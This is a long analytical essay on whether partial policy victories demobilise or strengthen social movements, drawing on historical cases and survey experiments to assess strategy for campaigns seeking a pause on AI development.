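In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that partial victories can weaken a movement even when its supporters haven't tired. Large anti-nuclear movements, he argues, arise when some experts and politicians lose faith in official policy and turn to the public for help. Once the government changes its language or returns to negotiations, those insiders feel heard again and no longer need the public's help. The movement's simple demand also seems less urgent, so its coalition is harder to hold together. The government can have this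 effect by looking capable of managing the problem, even if it doesn't solve it.

This account of how moderates leave is persuasive, but the freeze movement's decline doesn't prove it. Activists had also seen the House endorse a freeze and then fund a new missile, and their candidate had lost badly. Some of those who left may have thought the danger was passing, while others may have decided that protest was useless. Only the first group's departure would support the demobilisation prediction, because the second group would have left discouraged by defeat.

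### The dispute over the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all 2,692 of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty covered only a small part of the two arsenals, but within that part it went further than a freeze, which would have left existing missiles in place.

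In *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race*, Meyer (2012) argues that the movement's public pressure pushed the Reagan administration back to arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room for reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. He calls the result "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible". In *Why Movements Matter*, a study of the West German movement against the missiles, Breyman likewise argues that peace movements did more than American military spending to hasten the end of the Cold War.

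Sceptics point out that European protesters failed to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in 1983, and that those missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. If the protesters had won, NATO would have had little to trade for the Soviet missiles. The political scientist Beth Fischer gives another reason for doubt in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She argues that Reagan turned towards negotiation by January 1984 mainly because he had become more afraid of nuclear war, and she gives little weight to electoral pressure. A NATO exercise that seems to have alarmed Soviet commanders had shaken him, and so had *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

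Part of the disagreement is about evidence. Meyer distrusts memoirs and interviews with officials because leaders rarely admit that protesters influenced them on national security. He prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the movement. This approach is reasonable, but the changes in this case have several other good explanations. Reagan's fear of war was also partly connected to the movement, since about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when the freeze had made the subject prominent.

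The case for the movement's influence is strongest for Reagan's first offer to cancel the NATO missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. He made it in November 1981, five weeks after more than 250,000 people had marched in Bonn, and his administration had good reason to want an answer to the protests. The case is weakest for the final treaty, which also required a Soviet leader willing to accept that offer.

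The treaty came several years after the marches had peaked. If the movement helped bring it about, a movement can still make gains from its earlier strength while it is shrinking. Falling membership therefore does not necessarily make success less likely, although campaigners often assume it does.

Activists also have to recognise a win before it can encourage them. David Cortright, an American peace organiser, recalls that few activists noticed their part in ending the occupation of Iraq and nobody organised celebrations. They were grieving for the dead and regretted failing to prevent the invasion. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026) concludes from the nuclear freeze campaign that movements get no credit unless organisers claim it. Claiming credit is good for morale, though it adds to the temptation to claim too much.

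### How a victory can turn others against a movement

Wins can also provoke people who are neither members of the movement nor its target. In a 2022 article in a sociology journal, two researchers called this the "paradox of victory" and illustrated it with 2015 student protests against racism at two American universities.

At the University of Missouri, a student went on hunger strike and the football team refused to play until the university's president left. The president and the campus chancellor both resigned within days, and the governing board promised new spending on diversity. By Gamson's criteria, this was close to a full success. But state legislators were furious, and prospective students read about a campus in turmoil. Two years later, the number of new students had fallen by about a third, and the number of new Black students by 41 percent. State funding had grown 11 percent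 between 2012 and 2016, but fell almost 20 percent by 2018.

Students at Yale wanted the university to rename a college that honoured John C. Calhoun, a leading defender of slavery. Yale first refused, then appointed a committee to write general principles for renaming buildings. A second committee applied them to Calhoun. Yale renamed the college in 2017, with fairly broad acceptance among staff and former students. The number of Black students in the first-year class rose by 27 percent in the two years after the protests.

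The article concludes that researchers should distinguish a victory over the immediate target from lasting success, which it says requires a new and stable alignment among everyone with a stake in the issue, including allies, opponents, officials and the wider public. One of its examples is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 57 percent to 35 in 2001 but supported it by 62 to 32 in 2017, so the legal victories of those years rested on much wider agreement.

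The comparison between the universities is suggestive at best, because Yale is rich and private, while Missouri depends on tuition fees and a legislature that already disliked it. The article acknowledges these differences and argues that they show why the wider setting matters. That is fair, but it means the students' tactics may have had little to do with the outcome. Missouri's administrators also ignored the protesters for weeks, which made a confrontation more likely. More generally, nobody can tell whether an alignment is stable until years later, so the definition is more useful to historians than to a campaign judging whether it has succeeded.

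Signature counts and attendance figures don't show how secure a victory is. If a pause campaign won a strict law by one vote, with one party united against it, that law would be less secure than a milder one passed with support from both parties. An evaluation of the strict law should therefore consider who is now trying to repeal it.

### Experiments on complacency

Experiments can isolate one part of the demobilisation prediction, the claim that a small measure reduces public support for a larger one. Three American researchers tested this claim in six experiments published in 2019. The small measure was a "nudge" in which electricity companies would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out, and the large one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so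 they could choose the nudge without giving up the tax.

| Experiment | Backed the tax when it was the only option | Backed the tax when a nudge was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Second study, with the energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Second study, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |

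The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. The average effect across the environmental experiments was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Experts showed the effect too. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76 percent backed the tax when asked about it first, and 59 percent when asked about the nudge first.

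In the last experiment, asking people about the nudge before the tax lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 percent, but support was 72 percent when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve. The explanation barely affected support for the nudge. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to welcome a weak AI law and still say that it is weak.

Seth Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, found a similar effect from people's own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and asked half of them to check off the energy-saving actions they had taken. According to Stanford News (2017), this group was about 13 percent less likely to support a higher carbon tax. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which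 suggests that support falls only when people feel they have done enough. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand.

Other research points the other way. *Moderating spillover* finds that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and only under particular conditions, including that individuals rather than industry bear the cost. Montfort and colleagues (2023) surveyed Swiss voters shortly before the country narrowly rejected a climate law in a June 2021 referendum. Those who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, particularly if they were conservative. This is a correlation, and people who like climate policy may judge it more generously.

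Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) ran the experiment most relevant to the dispute between Francione and the welfare reformers, reported in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*. They randomly assigned 1,520 American adults to read about companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, about the cages themselves, or about traffic jams. Participants then answered questions about animal farming, such as whether they would support banning it.

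People who read about the reforms opposed animal farming slightly more than those who read about traffic, by 0.10 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the seven-point scale, the plausible range was from a 0.07-point fall in opposition to a 0.35-point rise. Any complacency caused by reading one article was therefore probably small, at least immediately afterwards. Harris and colleagues found no evidence for Francione's explanation, that news of reform makes people think farmers already treat animals well. The news seemed to make readers more optimistic about further reform, and this optimism was associated with slightly more opposition to farming.

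Reading about the cages had a clearer effect, 0.17 standard deviations compared with the traffic article. The gap between the two farming articles was too small to be conclusive. If the gap is real, a campaign that uses its publicity to celebrate wins has slightly less effect than one that describes the problem.

### How activists respond to success and failure

Most of these participants were ordinary members of the public. In *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*, Winnifred Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2022) instead recruited people who already took a side on issues such as abortion, immigration, gas drilling or same-sex marriage. In nine experiments with 1,663 participants in total, they asked people to imagine that they had taken part in a protest. They randomly assigned each person a protest that had either succeeded or failed, and that had used either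 conventional tactics, such as a march, or radical ones.

People who read about failure were more willing to take radical action than those who read about success. They were also more likely to feel unhappy about belonging to the movement, but more likely to say that it should redouble its efforts. Louis told Dolan (2022), in *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*, that the effect on radical intentions was small and varied between causes. An average can therefore hide a split between people who leave the movement and people who escalate.

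A real vote produced a similar pattern. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* followed Australians before and after the 2017 debate on same-sex marriage, which ended in legalisation. Success unified the 420 supporters in the sample. The 419 opponents divided into four groups, ranging from those who accepted defeat to those who became more committed.

*Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the nine experiments to build a computer simulation of a movement over many rounds of protest. A moderate movement survived when the authorities often gave way and members could persuade one another that a setback was partly a success. When the authorities kept refusing and nobody could reinterpret the result, people became inactive but more open to radical tactics.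 These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real movements, but they suggest that a movement that calls every concession a failure may lead its members to give up or escalate.

None of this research tested a partial victory. Participants learned that a protest had succeeded or failed, and the Australian supporters won what they had asked for. A member of PauseAI who hears about the Seoul commitments has to decide whether they were a success or a failure, and her decision probably depends on what the organisers tell her.

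### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they tested different kinds of progress. Werfel reminded people of their own sacrifices, and the nudge experiments offered a painless substitute for an expensive tax. In both, people had a reason to want the problem to be nearly solved, since they would otherwise have to pay. The egg experiment described a promise by companies and asked for opinions that cost nothing to give. If cost explains the difference, a halt to AI development should produce less complacency, because most people would expect companies to pay for it. Complacency could grow if voters believed that a halt would delay medicines or hurt their pensions.

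Survey experiments also can't show what happens inside an organisation. A random sample of 1,500 British adults would almost certainly include none of PauseAI UK's hundred or so reliable participants. Stanford News quotes Werfel saying it would be "way too strong" to apply his findings to lifelong environmental advocates. The surveys mostly measure opinions within minutes, whereas Meyer's coalitions broke up over years. They also leave out organisers, who tell members what a win means, and opponents, who respond to it.

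A campaign could fill some of this gap cheaply by testing two messages after its next partial win. It could split its mailing list at random, send one group a message that celebrates the win, and send the other a message that also explains what the measure fails to do and what comes next. Comparing the groups' attendance and donations over the following six months would show which message kept more people active.

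### When each prediction holds

Demobilisation seems more likely when:

- the measure removes the part of the problem that people can see, as the test ban removed fallout
- people would have to pay for the larger measure and can tell themselves that the smaller one is enough
- the coalition depends on insiders who mainly want the government to consult them again
- opponents receive compensation that entrenches the activity, such as the promise of more underground tests
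- the movement wins by a narrow margin and leaves powerful groups eager to reverse the result.

Momentum seems more likely when:

- supporters hear how little the measure does as well as that they won it
- organisers have a next demand ready, which fits advice in Raimi (2021), *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, to present actions as steps towards a higher goal
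- people can see that the measure works
- the measure gives campaigners something to use later, such as an amendment clause or a written promise
- most of the groups affected come to accept it.

The experiments support the points about cost and explanation fairly well. The evidence for the other points comes mainly from a few historical cases in which several things changed at once.

The Seoul commitments met some of the conditions for weakening a movement and some for strengthening it. They required little, sounded reassuring, and let governments appear to be managing the danger, which is how Meyer thinks movements lose their moderate allies. But they also gave PauseAI UK the written promise on which it based its letter to Google DeepMind. If campaigners had not still been paying attention fifteen months later, the promise would only have reassured people.

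## Whether reforms won in stages reached the full goal

Campaigners who accept partial measures often point to movements that won in stages. Britain banned its slave trade 26 years before it abolished slavery, and American opponents of abortion passed narrow restrictions for decades before the Supreme Court let states ban it outright. These histories cover far longer periods than any experiment on complacency, so they can show whether a movement that won part of its demand eventually got the rest, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the partial measure helped.

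### British slavery

The London committee formed in 1787 hoped slavery would end but asked only for an end to the slave trade. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) reports that William Wilberforce did not mention this larger hope in his first major speech to Parliament on the subject. In 1807 he even opposed a younger MP's proposal that children born to enslaved people should be free.

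Parliament banned the whole British slave trade in 1807, a year after passing a narrower measure. Abolitionists had backed the 1806 bill, which banned supplying enslaved people to France and its allies, and presented it as a way to hurt an enemy in wartime. Wilberforce kept silent during the debate to avoid alerting his opponents. Historians disagree about whether the 1806 Act cut off a quarter of the British trade or three quarters, but it revived the abolitionists' spirits.

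Activists treated the 1807 ban on the slave trade as an almost complete victory. Most expected slavery to die out within a few generations once planters could no longer buy people from Africa. The committee dissolved, its successor achieved little, and leading abolitionists said nothing in public about emancipation. James Stephen, a lawyer who advised them, may have been the only one who doubted that slavery would die out.

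Enforcement of the ban improved over time. The first fines were too small to deter traders, so Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811. Naval patrols later cut the trade from the coasts they covered by an estimated 75 percent. None of this helped people already enslaved in the colonies.

In 1823, sixteen years after Britain abolished the slave trade, abolitionists founded a new society to seek gradual emancipation. The House of Commons agreed to several reforms, including limits on whipping, but left colonial legislatures to enforce them, and planters mostly ignored them. Anthis and Anthis think this defiance pushed moderate politicians towards emancipation. The defiance also strengthened the case for immediate abolition, which Elizabeth Heyrick had made in 1824. In 1830 a women's society in Birmingham decided to withhold its yearly donation to the national society until the national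 society gave up gradualism.

The British antislavery movement was losing momentum by the end of the 1820s. Two events then changed its prospects. Enslaved people in Jamaica rose in a huge rebellion at the end of 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave more middle-class men the vote and removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 was a compromise. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. When the Act took effect in 1834, only children under six became free at once. Most others had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", unpaid for most of the week, for up to six years. Campaigners collected evidence of abuse and demanded an end to apprenticeship, and the colonies abandoned it in August 1838, two years early.

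This history shows that a movement can win a partial measure and still reach its full goal, but not that the 1807 ban on the slave trade brought emancipation closer. Parliament would almost certainly have rejected emancipation in 1807, but the movement then spent sixteen years waiting for a change that didn't happen.

Anthis and Anthis conclude that small reforms probably create more momentum than complacency under three conditions: advocates present them as steps towards ending the whole institution, they don't exaggerate how much the reforms help the victims, and the industry fails to carry the reforms out fully. The reforms of 1823 fit these conditions well, but the ban of 1807 fits them badly because abolitionists said little about emancipation and expected far too much from the ban. Anthis and Anthis derived the conditions largely from this one history, relying mainly on a single popular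 book, so the good fit doesn't test them. The last condition is also awkward for campaigners because it implies that a reform helps the movement more when opponents don't fully comply with it.

### Abortion in the United States

In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. Opponents of the ruling wanted the law to protect every fetus from conception, in every state, and at first they sought a constitutional amendment.

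The amendment that reached a Senate vote in June 1983 would have done much less. It stated only that the Constitution secured no right to abortion, which would have let legislatures ban the procedure without requiring them to. It got 49 votes, 18 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The movement had already split over this approach, because some activists refused to support an amendment that let states keep abortion legal. Senator Jesse Helms, one of their strongest allies, voted neither for nor against it.

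The larger organisations then concentrated on narrower laws, some of which they had pursued since the 1970s. Congress had stopped most federal funding of abortions for poor women in 1976. States added waiting periods, parental consent requirements and clinic rules, and by 2021 they had passed more than 1,300 restrictions. The National Right to Life Committee valued such laws because each might prevent some abortions and give the courts a chance to weaken *Roe*.

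A minority of anti-abortion activists called themselves abolitionists, after Garrison's movement, and argued that a law with exceptions authorises the abortions it doesn't forbid. They clashed openly with the majority in May 2022 over a Louisiana bill that would have let prosecutors charge women who had abortions with homicide. About seventy anti-abortion organisations signed a letter against prosecuting women, and legislators removed the provision.

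A month later, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. The case gave the court this opportunity through an incremental law, a Mississippi ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks that left the great majority legal. But the court had upheld the core of *Roe* in 1992. The difference in 2022 was its membership, which included three justices appointed by President Donald Trump. The movement had some influence on that membership too. Amenta and colleagues cite its lasting ties with the Republican Party as an example of how American movements gain influence through elections. Those ties may have done more to overturn *Roe* than any of the 1,300 restrictions.

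*Dobbs* gave the anti-abortion movement roughly what the 1983 amendment would have given it 39 years earlier, but not its full goal. About a dozen states banned nearly all abortions, but supporters of abortion rights won all seven state ballots on the subject in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, their measures passed in seven of ten states. Florida's measure failed with 57 percent of the vote because it needed 60 percent.

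The number of abortions also rose, from about 930,000 in 2020 to more than a million in both 2023 and 2024, according to estimates by the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights. Many women in states with bans travelled elsewhere or received pills by post. The bans did stop some abortions. Suzanne Bell and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the bans had led to about 22,000 additional births in fourteen states. An opponent of abortion could fairly call that a large direct benefit, although the national total was moving away from the movement's goal.

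### Cage-free eggs

Some groups that campaign against cages for hens mainly want to end the cages, so a cage-free pledge is a large part of their goal. Others want to end animal farming altogether and hope that cage-free pledges will lead there, though a pledge is a very small part of that goal.

American food companies made most of their cage-free egg pledges from about 2015. Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* reports that 229 major companies promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2025. Campaigners generally welcomed the pledges, although Francione and others rejected such reforms. Project Phoenix UK's *Have we lost our nerve as a movement?* accepts that each improvement eases suffering but questions whether activists are "asking for too little".

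Figures in USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture, show how American farms have changed.

| | End of 2012 | End of 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free share of hens | 9.6% | 17.8% | 46.4% |
| Cage-free hens | 28.3 million | 59.9 million | 146.4 million |
| Caged hens | 265.5 million | 276.1 million | 169.4 million |
| All hens | 293.8 million | 336.0 million | 315.8 million |

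The share of hens kept cage-free nearly doubled between 2012 and 2018, but the number of caged hens still rose by more than 10 million because farmers were adding cage-free hens to a growing flock. The number in cages has since fallen by more than 100 million. An evaluator who looked only at the percentage would have counted 2012 to 2018 as progress against cages.

By July 2026 the share was about 48 percent, based on USDA's count of 148.8 million cage-free hens (2026) and the total of 312 million hens in its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The pledges account for only part of the increase. Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws, including California, where campaigners had won a ballot measure. Bird flu has also raised the share. In the first three months of 2026, farmers lost 7.8 percent of their caged hens to outbreaks but only 1.8 percent of their non-organic cage-free hens.

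Campaigners track whether companies keep their pledges. In 2025, the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, found that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the number of companies at 1,147. The rate is impressive for voluntary promises, but it counts each pledge equally, even if one comes from a small restaurant chain and another from a supermarket that buys a thousand times as many eggs. It also leaves out every pledge due in 2025.

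Companies have a worse record on the later pledges. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reports that Campbell's and Hershey kept their promises, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed theirs and missed the deadline.

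Companies have also kept some worldwide pledges mainly in the West, and campaigners can shame them publicly but can't force them to comply. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, names ten international companies that had not confirmed meeting their 2025 pledges in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels complied with its policy, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever, which the Open Wing Alliance had praised in 2025, reached 100 percent in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and has since said it will end its worldwide commitment.

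There is no sign that the reforms have reduced animal farming overall. The United States had about 7 percent more laying hens in March 2026 than at the end of 2012, roughly in line with the growth of its human population. Chickens raised for meat are far more numerous, and USDA's *Weekly Poultry Slaughtered Under Federal Inspection* (2025) records 6.69 billion killed in 2025 through early October, 2 percent more than in the same period of 2024. Like Francione's own totals, these figures don't show what effect the reforms had, but campaigners can't cite cage-free eggs as a case of reform leading to abolition.

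Production can also move abroad. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) estimates that the European Union's imports of eggs and egg products rose in value from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, and that about nine in ten of these imports come from caged hens. Stricter European welfare rules are only one cause of the rise, as the EU also suspended tariffs on Ukrainian goods in 2022. The EU's proposal to replace its rules on cages is late, and Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering* describes a campaign to get it by the end of 2026.

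### Europe's pause on genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops got something close to what the pause campaigns want. The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth wanted to keep GM crops out of fields and food altogether.

This moratorium rested on a declaration rather than a law. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Together with other reluctant governments, they had enough votes to block them. Small protests may have brought this about, but the public had also just lived through the mad cow disease scandal, and supermarkets were already removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

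Campaigners welcomed the halt and kept pressing for permanent bans, including national and regional ones. The EU passed its labelling and tracing rules in 2003. Once these were in force, the governments' stated condition for the halt no longer applied, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import as food, despite objections from campaigners and several member states.

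Pressure from abroad had grown as well. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval process, in breach of a trade agreement. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. It made no recommendation about the moratorium, because that had ended, but it found fault with several national bans.

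Much of what campaigners wanted survived in another form. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, governments have been able to opt out of growing GM crops that the EU approves, and seventeen countries soon did so. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, and in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

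The moratorium didn't stop GM crops from spreading elsewhere. The area planted with them worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. The moratorium was a considerable success for campaigners who wanted to protect European fields, but it achieved very little for those who thought GM crops endangered the whole world. The goal of the pause campaigns is much more like that of the second group.

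### Why famous sequences mislead

People who argue for working in stages mention British abolition far more often than the GM moratorium. This is a form of selection bias. Few books cover movements that won a first measure and then faded, and modern campaigners have little reason to recall them.

Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars, too, tend to study strong or successful movements, and that detailed studies of failed ones are very rare. Amenta and colleagues find that most research consists of case studies of the largest movements, and that these studies usually conclude that the movement had influence. This bias can also hide successes. Kolb points out that comparisons of movements against nuclear power often neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where opponents prevented any nuclear plants from being built.

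The distortion can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 movements win a partial measure, and 20 of them later reach the full goal. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the 80 that stalled, readers will know of 19 cases. Of those, 15 (79 percent) reached the full goal, compared with 20 percent of all 100 movements.

A second problem with studying only victories is that almost every movement that won will have won something smaller first, whether or not the smaller win helped. This is because legislatures rarely do anything large in a single step. To find out whether small wins help, researchers would need to compare movements that accepted partial measures with similar ones that refused them, but few movements have refused consistently enough to be compared.

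The American campaign against the death penalty won a large partial victory that did not last. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, largely because juries imposed it arbitrarily. The ruling spared about 600 people on death row. No state had executed anyone since 1967, and many opponents believed none would again.

Instead, 35 states wrote new laws that gave juries more guidance. Some drew on a model code from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Harris (2021) writes in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* that the institute seems to have meant the code as a fundamental challenge to capital punishment, but that states used it to introduce and defend new death penalty laws. The court upheld several of these laws in 1976. Executions resumed in 1977, and states and the federal government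 have since carried out more than 1,600.

*Furman* and the GM moratorium ended in similar ways. Each halt rested on a procedural fault, so officials could lift it by correcting the fault without settling the larger dispute. An AI pause that lasted "until companies have independent auditors" would have the same weakness, because companies would hire auditors and resume development whether or not anybody had learned to control superintelligence. A condition about the systems themselves, such as proof that developers can control them, would be harder to satisfy through a procedural fix alone.

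Of these five movements, only British abolitionists reached their full goal. The cases weren't chosen at random, so one in five isn't a reliable success rate, but the British case alone would give too favorable a picture of reform in stages.

### An attempt at systematic comparison

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how moral concern expands, has tried to compare movements more systematically. It published case studies of British antislavery, Fair Trade, and the American anti-abortion, anti-death-penalty and prisoners' rights movements. Harris combined these with several studies by others, such as reports on children's rights and environmentalism, and scored each movement's success in changing institutions, behaviour and public opinion, and in winning acceptance from the institutions it targeted. Harris also scored how much each movement relied on various tactics,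 then looked for correlations between tactics and success.

Harris finds evidence that small reforms don't prevent more radical ones later, but that they can have harmful side effects. Lawsuits over prison conditions may have encouraged states to build more prisons, and Fair Trade's standards seem to have slipped as it worked with mainstream companies. Small reforms can also distract campaigners from larger problems. American campaigners for prisoners won small improvements while doing little to stop the rapid growth of the prison population.

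The correlations are much weaker evidence than the word "systematic" suggests, and Harris is open about many of their limits. One researcher assigned the scores, partly from rough impressions, and there were very few cases. With five movements, a rank correlation passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the two rankings match perfectly, and with ten, the correlation has to be above about 0.65. If a researcher tests forty unrelated pairs of variables, about two will pass by chance.

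The scores also depend on when researchers assign them. In June 2021, Harris counted the American anti-abortion movement among the less successful ones. Less than a year later, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. A researcher in 1973 could have made the opposite mistake by scoring the campaign against the death penalty as highly successful. Neither mistake would be careless, since both movements were still active and nobody could know their eventual outcomes.

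### What differed between the cases

The five cases differ in ways that matter for judging a new partial measure.

| Case | Could the first measure stand alone? | What enforced it? | Did activists renew the larger demand? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | Yes: ships carried fewer people into slavery | Criminal law and naval patrols | Yes, after sixteen years | 31 years from the ban on the trade to the end of apprenticeship |
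| Abortion | Yes, by the movement's own standards | State laws and courts | Yes, continually | 49 years from *Roe* to *Dobbs*, with the full goal still unmet |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes, for the hens | Laws in ten states; elsewhere, publicity | Yes on cages; divided on ending farming | At the average pace since 2012, American cages would last until about 2045 |
| GM crops | Yes in Europe, hardly at all worldwide | Governments' votes, then EU law | Yes, through national and regional bans | The pause lasted under six years |
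| Death penalty | Yes: it spared about 600 people | The Supreme Court alone | Yes, but mainly in court | The ruling held for four years |

In all five cases, the first measure did some good by the movement's own standards, whether or not further reforms followed. A movement in that position has less to lose if it is wrong about what the measure will lead to than a campaign that accepts an AI reporting law in the hope of preventing extinction.

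Learning to enforce one measure helped less with enforcing the next than incrementalists hope. The navy became fairly good at catching slave ships, but its patrols had no power over plantations in Jamaica. European labelling rules lasted longer than the moratorium they replaced, but they regulate the sale of GM food without forbidding it. An AI office that learns to check safety reports might be no better prepared to stop a training run, unless the first law also gives it the power to inspect data centres.

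Movements that won part of their goal seem to have needed to keep demanding the rest, but doing so did not guarantee that they would get it. British abolitionists made no progress on emancipation until they asked for it again, and they later shortened apprenticeship by continuing to campaign after the 1833 Act. But opponents of abortion renewed their demand every year for decades, and opponents of GM crops campaigned throughout the moratorium, and neither got everything they wanted. The evidence that renewing the demand matters therefore comes mainly from the period when British abolitionists had stopped asking for emancipation.

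### Why a deadline changes the lesson

Most of these movements could lose for a generation and still succeed later. Delay was terrible for the people who lived and died in slavery, but Parliament could still free the survivors in 1838. If the pause campaigns are right about the danger, they can't recover this way, because a halt would be useless once somebody had built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

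Suppose a movement has won its first measure and has the same chance of complete victory each year. If victory takes 26 years on average, as long as Britain took to get from the 1807 ban to the 1833 Act, the yearly chance is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent. The chance of winning within five years is then:

1 − (25 ÷ 26)⁵ = 18 percent

This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the pace of a movement that succeeded. A campaign that expects superintelligence in five years and plans to follow the British sequence will therefore very likely be too late.

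The chance of victory varies from year to year. British emancipation came one year after the Reform Act, and *Dobbs* came less than two years after Trump's third appointment to the Supreme Court. In both cases a long period of slow progress ended soon after power changed hands. When that happened, the British movement had a national network of local societies, and the American movement had a law on its way to the court. The pause campaigns could prepare in similar ways, but they can't wait decades, and they have little control over when such a change comes.

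A partial measure on AI can also postpone the deadline, which the 1807 ban could not do. In the same example, a measure that delays superintelligence by two years gives the movement seven years instead of five and raises its chance of winning in time from 18 to 24 percent. A reporting law that slows nobody down adds no time, so to help as much it would have to raise the yearly chance of victory from about 4 percent to more than 5 percent.

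## Whether uncompromising demands help or harm moderate gains

Campaigns affect one another's chances of success. PauseAI might never get a treaty but still make it easier for Encode to get a law on safety plans passed, because the law seems mild to legislators compared with a global halt. It might also make Encode's work harder, if legislators start to think of everyone who worries about AI as a crank. An evaluator who scored PauseAI only on whether it got a treaty would miss either effect.

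### Flank effects, anchoring and the Overton window

In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines uses the title phrase to describe how radical groups help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the radicals' bad reputation damages theirs.

Anchoring is the tendency of the first figure proposed in a negotiation to pull the final settlement towards it. Someone who asks £300,000 for a house usually ends up with more than someone who asks £260,000, even if both would have accepted £250,000. But anchoring requires two sides bargaining over the same thing, and PauseAI rarely takes part when legislators bargain over a bill. The legislators' opening offer is more likely to be an earlier or stronger bill. California's SB 1047 may have played that role for SB 53, although Revanur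 mainly credits the coalition and the expert commission that came out of SB 1047.

The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, is the range of policies a politician can support without seeming too extreme to elect. A demand from outside the range may widen it as people get used to hearing the idea, even if it doesn't improve anyone's opinion of moderate groups.

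A positive flank effect and a shift in the Overton window would leave different evidence, but Social Change Lab and many campaigners treat them as the same thing.

| Mechanism | What should happen if a demand for a pause works this way |
|---|---|
| Positive radical flank effect | Moderate safety groups gain support, money or laws, even if PauseAI stays unpopular |
| Anchoring | The final law is stricter than a milder opening demand would have produced |
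| Wider Overton window | More politicians speak up for a pause, or for strict rules, without losing standing |

### Radical aims and radical tactics

A group can be radical in what it asks for, in how it acts, or in its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) draw this distinction in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* PauseAI's aim is radical, since a worldwide halt would be an enormous change, but its marches, emails and briefings are ordinary. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has used more radical tactics, blockading the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

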